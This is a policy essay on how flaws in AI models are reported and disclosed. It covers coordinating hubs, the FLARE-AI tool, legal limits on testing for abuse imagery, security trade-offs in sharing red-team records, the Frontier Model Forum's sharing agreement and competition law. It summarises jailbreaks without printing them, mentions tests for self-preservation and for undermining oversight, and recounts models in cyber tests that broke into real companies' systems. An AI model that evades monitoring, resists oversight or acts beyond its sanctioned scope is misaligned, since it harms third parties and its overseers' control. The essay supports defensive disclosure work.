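In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the person reporting a flaw accessed it and where that person was, because the same model can behave differently in different products and laws vary by country. Most existing forms include only a field for the model's name or leave an open box for everything else.

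The 2025 proposal would send the report to a central hub called a Disclosure Coordination Center. The hub would work out who else the fault affects and pass the report to them. Depending on the fault, the recipients could include suppliers of training data, model developers, hosting services, companies that build apps on the models, and government agencies. For a sensitive flaw, the hub would set a date for telling the public and deal with requests for more time. (How long to withhold a dangerous finding is a security question.)

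The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has been a hub of this kind for software security since 1988. It takes in vulnerability reports, helps affected companies agree on fixes, and then publishes advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an AI version that would also check who is submitting, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, pay rewards from a fund supplied by developers, and publish statistics on how long repairs take. Developers now usually grade reports themselves against unpublished criteria, and they have a reason to mark successful jailbreaks as minor because they like to advertise that their models resist attack.

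### One fault in four chatbots

Suppose the lecturer's table trick also works on the chatbots of a health insurer, a hospital and a supermarket, each using a different developer's model. She has tried it only on the pharmacy assistant, so she doesn't know this.

| Day | Without a hub | With a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She emails the pharmacy assistant's developer | She sends one report to the hub |
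| 3 | She has received an automated reply | The hub has repeated her test, tried it on other chatbots and alerted all four developers |
| 20 | The pharmacy assistant's developer blocks the trick and tells no one else | The same developer blocks the trick and shares its method through the hub |
| 40 | The other three developers still don't know | The insurer's and supermarket's developers have fixed it; the hospital's needs more time because its fix broke a dosing tool for nurses |
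| 90 | She publishes, and the other three developers find out at the same time as any attackers | The hub delays publication by two weeks for the hospital |
| 104 | Some of the three may have fixed it | All four have fixed it; the hub publishes an advisory and credits her |

The lecturer could do some of the hub's work herself if she thought to try the trick on other systems and had the time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. If she had reported the trick through a paid programme, she might not be free to tell other developers about it. Anthropic's terms for its restricted programme forbid disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside it without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether such agreements let a researcher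 warn other developers.

The pharmacy assistant's developer could also warn other developers. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports from outsiders with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

The hub would need to find everyone affected, which is often difficult because a business may not say which model its chatbot uses. If nobody realises that the hospital has a chatbot of this kind, the chatbot's developer might learn of the trick only when the advisory comes out. The hub would also hold descriptions of faults that developers haven't fixed, which attackers would have good reason to try to steal.

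### What exists by late 2026

On July 1, 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a free tool that produces flaw reports and can send them to several organisations at once. They and their co-authors had surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports.

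A reporter using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next. The reporter must complete six fields and can fill in up to about 30. The tool then suggests recipients and produces a file that their software can read. A reporter who doesn't trust the delivery system can download the file and send it herself.

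At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from the tool, which Zhu and colleagues call a demo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that it can send submissions into the CERT Coordination Center's process but that the project depends on developers choosing to take part.

FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports centrally, so it has no store of unfixed faults that someone could steal. For the same reason, it can't detect when a developer has ignored a report for a month, though a recipient such as the CERT Coordination Center could follow up. A dedicated AI hub, with its own staff to test and grade reports and set publication dates, is still a proposal. The White House has created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, but Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a system for receiving and patching cyber vulnerabilities, so the lecturer's table trick would probably fall outside its scope.

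Developers might worry that easier reporting would bring them too many weak reports. Someone who dislikes an answer about vitamins can complete six fields as easily as the lecturer can, and a tool that sends each report to ten companies would send the weak ones too. Longpre and colleagues found that people who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on them.

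FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both by asking only relevant questions and sorting reports early. Including steps to reproduce the flaw and a measure of how often it occurs would also help developers reject weak claims quickly. A staffed hub could check each report once for all recipients, but someone would have to pay for that work. Security researchers have tried early versions of the form on real flaws, which helped the designers fix confusing questions. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on the number of reports and the time needed to sort them for later research, so the worry about a flood of reports is unresolved.

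### Material that is illegal to create or hold

A fault that lets a model produce child sexual abuse imagery is much harder to test and report. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that British law generally treats AI-generated images that look like photographs the same as real photographs. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is generally illegal in the United States too. A tester whose attack succeeds may therefore commit an offence by creating the image, and could commit others by saving it as evidence or sending it to the developer.

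A company's safe harbour can't solve this, because it covers only the company's own legal claims and doesn't bind prosecutors. Reporting systems don't help much either. Of the 12 systems Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material. FLARE-AI doesn't accept these reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

Testers can look for indirect evidence instead. Thorn, a nonprofit that develops child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to produce both images of children and images of nude adults can combine them into abuse imagery. A tester could check for each ability separately and share the result without creating anything illegal.

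But this method can't reliably show that a repair has worked. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles describes a preliminary experiment with a harmless combination. Her team filtered out about 94 percent of the training data for one concept, such as images of children, and the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. A developer that had removed most pictures of children from its training data would still need to test for the forbidden combination.

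The restrictions also slow down organisations that specialise in this work. Thorn's engineers told Mithani that they sometimes have to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to store and review the material. They would do more red-teaming themselves if they knew which parts were legal.

The UK has begun to create a system of authorised testing. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, lets a minister make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to specified offences. These include making, possessing and distributing indecent images of children, and several offences involving other obscene or intimate images. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw authorisation, and the regulations can make it a crime to break the conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers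 and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The government also planned an expert group to prevent leaks and support testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

The section protects a tester only if regulations have created the defence and the minister has authorised the tester. The defence can cover activities "in connection with" testing, which might include passing an image to the developer as evidence. The regulations would need to make clear whether the developer also needs authorisation to receive the image. Otherwise a charity could lawfully find a fault but be unable to show it to the developer, who has to fix it.

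The United States had no equivalent federal protection when Mithani examined the law in September 2025. Arkansas and some other states had made exceptions for adversarial testing, but these didn't protect testers from stricter federal law. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had federal authorisation to handle the material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for testing. The Justice Department could also publish a letter promising not to prosecute, but a later administration could withdraw it. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to allow a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work, though state laws wouldn't remove the federal risk.

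The fear that offenders will pose as testers is especially serious here, because the protection would let them create and keep the material. Pfefferkorn would therefore limit immunity to a company's employees and people who have a contract with it. The UK's authorisations serve a similar purpose, though they could include independent charities. Both approaches seem justified, but neither would protect someone like the lecturer, who tests a system without permission. If she suspected this kind of fault, she would have to stop before confirming it and tell an authorised body what she had seen.

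## Security: findings that could help an attacker

The security objection to sharing a record is that someone could use it to cause harm. This can be a good reason to withhold the record even when the developer has no trade secret to protect and no lawsuit to fear. The harm would fall mostly on people outside the company, so the developer can't waive the objection on their behalf.

The security objection depends on what a record would let a reader do, regardless of how it makes the developer look. The finding that the pharmacy assistant gave out fatal doses for 34 of 50 medicines is embarrassing, but an attacker would want the blank table that got those answers.

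### Dangerous content in a record

Some records show ways around a model's safeguards, such as the lecturer's table or the six messages the red-teamer sent while posing as a nursing instructor. Copying these methods takes little skill.

Other records contain hazardous knowledge that a tester got out of the model or that experts wrote down to grade its answers. Instructions for culturing a pathogen remain dangerous even after the developer has fixed the model that gave them.

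A record may also describe weaknesses in the developer's own systems, such as a gap in its monitoring of internal agents. An intruder could use the gap to steal model weights, and an agent could use it to act unobserved.

A single transcript can contain all of this, but few readers need all of it. An engineer repairing a safeguard needs the prompts but can usually do without the pathogen instructions, while a biologist judging how dangerous those instructions are doesn't need the prompts.

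The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls information that may be harmful to share "information hazards". Biosecurity researchers also worry about attention hazards, where a publication gives people a dangerous idea or makes them think it is worth trying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in bioscience could match or beat experts on computer-based tasks when they used a language model. The paper acknowledges that this finding could be an attention hazard, but argues that hiding it would hold back governance, training and access controls. That seems right for a general finding, which may encourage an attacker but doesn't supply a method.

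The law also affects which records exist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study how AI could assist weapons development may inadvertently break national security laws or the biological and chemical weapons treaties. They often test harmless procedures instead, such as synthesising medicines or culturing low-risk bacteria. The resulting records are safer to share, but what they show about weapons is less certain.

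### What the argument for withholding requires

To refuse a particular request on security grounds, a developer needs four premises:

1. An attacker would learn something useful from the record that they couldn't easily find elsewhere.
2. The recipient might leak or misuse it.
3. Nobody can fix the fault before that happens.
4. A less detailed version wouldn't serve the recipient's purpose.

If all four premises are true, neither a delay nor an edited copy will remove the danger. The developer must still weigh that danger against the good the recipient could do with the record. If any premise is false, the developer can usually share something.

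Some findings contain nothing new to attackers, such as a lethal dose printed on every packet or a jailbreak that has circulated on public forums for months. But a record showing which of a hundred circulating jailbreaks still work would save an attacker time.

The risk that a record will leak depends on who sees it and how they see it. Sending it back to the tester who found the fault adds almost no risk, and letting an official read it in a locked room adds little.

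If the developer can block an attack within a day, the recipient only has to wait for the fix. Waiting doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't update copies people have already downloaded.

A less detailed version is enough for most members of the public and for business customers, such as a pharmacy deciding whether to switch off the assistant.

### Three cases

If the nursing-instructor trick worked on only one assistant, revealed a dose that was already common knowledge, and no longer works, the developer has little reason to withhold the transcript. Before sharing it, the developer should check that reworded versions also fail and that no customer is still using the old model. OpenAI says it tested its Astra model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, which is a good way to catch old faults that have returned. If the trick had produced instructions for culturing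 a pathogen, the developer could share the prompts and delete the answer.

The lecturer's table is a harder case because it works on four developers' models. If none of them has fixed it, an attacker could use the transcript the day it leaked. The public needs only a warning, but engineers at the four companies need the full transcript to reproduce the fault. They should get it immediately, while publication of the method waits. If one company never finds a fix, the method will be just as dangerous when the delay ends.

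If virologists write model answers for a biology evaluation, explaining why certain laboratory procedures fail, someone trying to grow a pathogen could use those answers whether or not any AI passed the test. The answers can't be patched like a software flaw, and they would probably still be useful in five years. Most readers need only a rough idea of the questions, so the testers can publish a sample. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle biosecurity risks, makes two paired examples public and restricts access to the full set of 107 evaluations. A scientist who suspected mistakes in an answer key would need to see the key itself, preferably under supervision.

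### Delays, summaries and named recipients

Delaying disclosure gives developers time to repair a fault. Proposals for reporting AI flaws usually allow 90 days, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) gives 12 months as an example for specific model vulnerabilities found in biological evaluations. With the longer delay, customers unknowingly rely on a faulty system for longer, and the developer has less reason to hurry.

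A severity summary can show how bad a problem is without revealing how to exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing an overall risk level, such as medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. These levels are hard to compare if every company sets its own scale. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, therefore proposes shared benchmarks and standard reporting of how easily people can bypass safeguards. A regulator would learn much more from "experts needed 40 hours to get past the filter" than from "medium risk", and the added detail would give an attacker little practical help.

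A developer can also send details only to those who can act on them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities during testing, and OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports support among workshop participants for sharing general insights widely and sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. Some participants thought the structure of a risk model might be more useful to others than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and less likely to apply elsewhere.

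The same approach can determine what testers receive. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a scheme in which a company that prioritizes information security might disclose only a model's standing instructions, permissions and tools, while one that prioritizes accurate testing might also explain the architecture of the software that lets the model act as an agent.

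When details go only to named recipients, it matters who chooses the recipients. A developer that draws up its own list of trusted experts could leave out its critics.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The Forum's brief, dated March 18, 2025, sorts information from biological evaluations into three tiers. It covers benchmarks, red-teaming, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task. Its default rule is that developers should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create a hazard.

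| Tier | Recipients | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Anyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, safe examples, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and ways testers enhanced the model's abilities |
| Private disclosure | The developer and others who need the information to act, such as the evaluator or a national security agency | Specific model vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

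Many items can change tier depending on the results. A report should normally name the model, for example, but the Frontier Model Forum says not to publish the fact that a particular model has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. It also says evaluators should name a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts may be able to help. Its brief doesn't make clear which rule applies when a dangerous vulnerability is found in a public model.

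Changing the tier according to the results could also make the public record misleadingly reassuring, because companies would publish details of tests that went well and withhold details of those that went badly. Some experts cited in the brief want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders do need evidence to check such a claim, but this openness would put even more of the published detail in the reassuring reports.

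The tiers also work poorly for flaws that transfer between models. Other developers belong to the trusted networks, which may learn that a model is exploitable but not which model or how. That wouldn't be enough for them to fix the lecturer's table trick. A rival developer could receive the method under the private tier if it counted as someone who needs the information to act, and the brief would be more useful if it said explicitly that rivals can count.

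### Later reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more exact standard that August, with 28 criteria for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. One is to include at least one sample question and answer. The paper's illustration blacks out the pathogen, the genetic changes and the laboratory steps, but still shows what sort of task the question sets and how its difficulty compares with the rest of the test.

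When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues let the developer share them with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the developer's own report. This makes it harder for the developer to use security as an excuse, because someone outside the company has seen the unpublished details. Readers still have to trust that the independent party had enough time and expertise.

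STREAM calls for public reports to describe elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model, in detail. The Forum leaves these techniques to trusted networks because its experts couldn't agree to publish them. STREAM's first version wasn't designed for red-teaming or uplift studies, although many of its criteria would suit them. A newer format, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), asks developers how they balance transparency against security, privacy and misuse concerns, and how they address the risk of selective reporting.

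Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM reporting standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard, and none gave an example question or full details of elicitation. Anthropic's report covered a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or make plans.

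Security may explain some of these omissions, but other missing details wouldn't have helped anyone make a weapon. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test that asked for a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later used the harder format it recommends, in which a model must pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers also needed to know that the easier one might hide an improvement.

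### From Anthropic's 2022 dataset to the 2026 system cards

Anthropic was once much more open about its attack records. In 2022, it published 38,961 red-team attacks on its own models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 American crowdworkers tried to make chat models say harmful things. Each record contained the whole conversation, the type and size of the model, and the attacker's rating of how well the attack worked.

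Ganguli and colleagues wanted to make sharing such findings a norm so that the field could learn from failures faster. Other researchers could use the data to build filters or automate red-teaming. Few could afford to collect it themselves, because the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

Ganguli and colleagues also listed reasons not to publish. People could train a deliberately harmful model on the data, use it to attack deployed systems, or pick out nasty examples to embarrass Anthropic. They reviewed a sample of the data, removed text that looked like personal information, and consulted academics and representatives of three other companies. Most of those consulted favoured release. The team thought the benefits outweighed the harm, but said they had made the decision "in a vacuum" and would have preferred to discuss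 it in a neutral forum.

The decision looks reasonable for the models of the time, but some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and the team wasn't sure it had the expertise to judge the answers. With today's models, an expert should check such answers before anyone publishes them.

In 2026, developers' published accounts of red-teaming focused more on summary results. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says Astra responds more safely to difficult requests from human red-teamers. Readers can use such statements to compare one company's models, but not to repeat an attack or work out which attacks succeeded.

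Readers also need to know which safeguards were active during a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model with different levels of safeguards, so a jailbreak result for one could be quite wrong for the other. GovAI recommends reporting whether safeguards are adequate for each major way a company offers a model.

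Testers can publish an unfavourable conclusion without the dangerous details. SecureBio, for example, said its question sets range from general biology to practical troubleshooting of agents that could be used as weapons. It concluded that the OpenAI models it tested remain a critical biosecurity consideration because they could help experts plan. It also said it hadn't systematically tested whether users could jailbreak the safeguards.

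Today's models are more capable, which gives developers a good reason to publish fewer complete attacks. But Ganguli and colleagues noted in 2022 that companies also have strong incentives not to share red-team data, because it can be embarrassing. Developers could help researchers by releasing attacks on retired models, after experts have removed hazardous answers and checked that the attacks no longer work on current models.

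### Whether disclosure helps defenders or attackers more

People who favour disclosure often point to software security. CSET calls public disclosure practices essential to a secure software ecosystem, but offers no measurements. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* says that software, unlike AI, has established reporting systems and legal protections, and that Google pays more than $12 million a year for reports of flaws. These payments suggest that companies value private reports, but they don't show that publishing the details afterwards does more good than harm.

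There is better evidence that AI developers can turn attack records into defences. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two answers, then used their choices to train a model that scores harmfulness. An assistant that generated 16 answers and kept only the two that scored as least harmful was the hardest to attack at every model size Ganguli and colleagues tested, though often because it was evasive. But Anthropic controlled the models and could retrain them. A hospital that uses someone else's model could do much less with the same records.

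Attackers can also learn from publications, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did from ExploitGym's paper. Neither example shows whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, because that would require comparing what happened after disclosure with what would have happened without it.

Fixing a model also differs from fixing software in several ways. A software patch can often remove a particular error, whereas retraining a model usually makes a bad answer less likely without ruling it out. Even after OpenAI's improvements, Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve in the cyber jailbreak tests. OpenAI has other safeguards that may catch some of those requests, but an attacker who knows that a method used to work has a good starting point for finding a variant. Fixes for some jailbreaks may be more thorough, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can update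 it for everyone at once, without waiting for customers to install a patch.

These differences strengthen the case for telling affected developers quickly and privately, but they also make it riskier than in software to set a fixed date for publishing the method. When the date arrives, an outside body could check whether the fix withstands variants of the attack. If it doesn't, the developer could disclose how severe the fault is and that the fix failed, but withhold the method. This would keep some pressure on the developer without giving attackers the prompt. Hazardous knowledge is a separate case, because fixing the model doesn't make a pathogen protocol safer to publish.

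## Sharing between competing developers

Telling affected developers quickly and privately usually means telling competitors. The pharmacy assistant's developer, for example, could not warn a rival chatbot's developer about the lecturer's table trick without explaining how its own product failed.

### Why rivals share, and why they hold back

Developers' models have many faults in common because developers build them in similar ways, train them on overlapping text and hire the same outside testers. Developers also face the same attackers. A group that loses its account at one company can open one at another the same day. In June 2026, Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of a cyberattack (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A description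 of how such a group works is useful to any company it might try next.

A serious accident at one company can hurt the others, for example if lawmakers respond with strict rules for the whole industry. A developer therefore benefits when a rival fixes a fault, but usually less than the rival does.

Suppose a warning about a flaw is worth 5 to the company that receives it, while the sender's staff time, embarrassment and lost advantage amount to a loss of 2. If two companies warn each other, each gains 3. If only one does, it loses 2 and the other gains 5. Each company is therefore better off by 2 if it keeps quiet, whatever its rival does, but if both keep quiet, neither gains anything. A company would share without any promise of return only if it valued its rival's fixing the flaw at more than 2.

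Repeated exchange can change this, because companies can stop warning a rival that never warns them. But they would have to notice that the rival was withholding jailbreaks, which is hard because a developer that has received thirty and passed on five may have found only five or as many as fifty.

### What competition law forbids

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output break it almost automatically, but exchanging information is less clear-cut. In a 1978 case about gypsum board makers, the Supreme Court said that even exchanging price data isn't always harmful, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most. European Union law is stricter. An exchange that reduces uncertainty about how a rival will behave in the market can be illegal,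 even if it happens at a single meeting.

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so courts would look closely at what they tell one another. But most test failures reveal nothing about prices or output. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is typically technical and very different from prices or business plans. They weren't writing about AI, but their reasoning fits jailbreaks well.

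| Risk under competition law | Test data | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The attack prompt; the attackers' methods; the repair that worked | Each company can protect its own model and still decides its own prices and products |
| Doubtful | Results for an unreleased model; the cost of a safeguard; how often each assistant refuses requests | Rivals may learn what a company will launch and when, or settle on the same level of caution |
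| High | Release dates, prices and planned computing power; a joint decision to delay a model, refuse a customer or cap testers' fees | Companies stop competing on the point, or can easily do so |

One red-team report can contain all three. If the pharmacy assistant's developer wrote that the nursing-instructor trick "still works on the version we launch on May 6 at half the current price", the rival's engineers would need to know only that the trick still works. The developer should delete the launch date and price before sending the report, and have a lawyer check the doubtful items.

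An agreement to slow down is legally much riskier than an exchange of jailbreaks. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to pace its development. Lawyers warned that coordination between the large laboratories could count as restricting output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety work, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought none was needed. An exemption seems unnecessary for sharing jailbreaks but worth considering for any agreement to delay a model.

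Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that month that the three rivals were cooperating on safety, but Lehane gave no details, so it is hard to say which kind of coordination is under way. In his testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, which suggests that even companies that already have a sharing agreement want more certainty.

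### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main formal channel between rivals is the information-sharing agreement that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025. The Forum said in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary and concerns major risks to national security and public safety.

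The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways of defeating a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. For example, a company might describe a group that tried to steal its model weights. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

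The agreement would clearly cover the nursing-instructor trick once it produced instructions for culturing a pathogen. It is less clear that the agreement would cover the trick if it produced only the lethal dose of a painkiller. That is also a jailbreak, but the Frontier Model Forum says the agreement is for the most serious and distinctive risks of frontier AI. The agreement would almost certainly not cover the complaint agent that closed dangerous cases, even if every developer's agents did the same.

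A company that receives information may use it for nine purposes:

1. detecting threats
2. developing models more safely
3. preparing for incidents
4. designing evaluations
5. strengthening safeguards
6. doing safety research
7. writing internal safety guidance
8. monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access
9. finding weaknesses in its own systems

The Forum limits all nine to safety and security. For example, a member could train its model to refuse a jailbreak sent by a rival, but it couldn't quote the jailbreak in an advertisement.

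The boundary between safety and capability work is harder to enforce inside a research team. Engineers who generate artificial training data to close a known safety gap may also work on the model's general abilities. If one developer reports that its new model can work alone for several days, a rival's researchers may change their plans without copying anything.

According to the Forum, its legal and technical infrastructure keeps exchanges secure and confidential, protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law. Its announcement, progress update and May 2026 brief don't explain how, including whether a lawyer checks each message, whether recipients learn who sent it, and what happens to a company that misuses it.

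### What members have shared

The Forum began with small trials. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported wider use of its information-sharing agreement. According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions about subjects such as biology that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. In May it said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

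Meserole added little about the content in his June testimony. He told the subcommittee that the private channel carries information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats, and referred members to the February update for details.

All these claims of benefit come from the Forum, which receives industry funding. It hasn't published how many findings members shared, which companies sent them or how long repairs took. Nor has it described any fault that one member fixed because another had warned it. Some secrecy makes sense, since a list of shared jailbreaks would help attackers. But a statement such as "members exchanged 40 jailbreaks, and the median repair took 12 days" would let outsiders judge whether the channel works without helping anyone attack a model.

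### Copied models as a test of the scope

Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the three companies were also exchanging information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that were training models on the output of American ones. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, has many legitimate uses, but these competitors were allegedly breaking the companies' terms of service.

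The safety argument for this, as Meserole explained to the subcommittee, is that the copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copier then releases the model openly, anyone can use it without restriction, including state-linked groups, which can use it to attack American infrastructure.

The commercial motive is at least as clear. Even a perfectly safe copy would take customers from the company that paid to develop the original, so that company would want to stop it.

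Information about copying fits the agreement fairly well. Detecting threats is a permitted use, and linked accounts and unusual bursts of questions could be signs of a threat if breaking the terms of service counts as unauthorised access. But the exchange probably served both safety and commercial purposes, because blocking a copier's account protects both the public and the company's revenue. This makes it harder to reconcile with the rule that members may act only for safety and security.

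How the companies respond to a warning matters more than the label. A company that receives a warning and decides independently whether to close an account has a good defence under competition law. If the three companies decided together which customers to refuse, their agreement would start to look like a boycott. Meserole noted that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, which suggests that the Forum is also unsure where the legal limit is.

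Information about copying is also unusually easy for rivals to share, because the sender doesn't have to admit that its own model failed a test, and the same copier harms every company. Their cooperation on copying is weak evidence of whether they would share something embarrassing.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models through an API. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings on August 27.

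Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery of users, attempts to preserve themselves, willingness to help with misuse, and efforts to undermine oversight. It found that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, cooperating more readily with simulated misuse, including requests about drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks.

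OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's models answered far more of them and got more wrong.

This was useful evidence because each company ran tests that the other hadn't designed its models around, and both published results that were unflattering to themselves as well as their rival. Testers from a competing laboratory also know a lot about how such models fail.

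Each company still had much narrower access than an embedded tester would. Neither examined the other's unreleased models, training methods or internal monitoring. The companies said they weren't attempting exact comparisons, because each knew its own models far better and a fair comparison would be difficult. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out, so they covered models it was already replacing.

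The arrangement was also vulnerable to commercial disputes. At the start of that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. Two rivals that want to test each other's models regularly would be wise to cover testing access in a separate contract, so that a dispute over something else can't end it.

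### The breaches during outside cyber tests

In 2026, four members of the Forum had the same accident when their models got onto the real internet during tests and broke into other organisations' systems. The four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had all hired Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills in simulated networks.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. One fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude couldn't reach the simulated company, it attacked the real one, took login credentials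 and got into a database.

The companies' statements and press reports give the following order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents takes place |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI publishes its account of the separate attack on Hugging Face |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins reviewing its old tests because of OpenAI's account, and stops all cyber evaluations |
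| July 24 | Anthropic has identified its three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the organisations affected |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notifies Google |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its own |
| August 5 | Meta confirms that its Muse Spark model broke into another company |
| September | Google confirms the Gemini breaches |

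Meta also learned of its breach from Irregular, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026), but Meta hasn't said when. Irregular has said it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July, according to Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*. If so, Meta heard at about the same time as Google and OpenAI.

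No public record shows that any of the four developers privately warned another. Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the victims, but it didn't encourage other laboratories to check their own tests until it published. OpenAI (2026) says it heard from Irregular, which had also mentioned related incidents at other laboratories. One developer may have warned another through the Forum without anyone disclosing it. In the only recorded case of one developer helping another, OpenAI's public account of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to start its own investigation.

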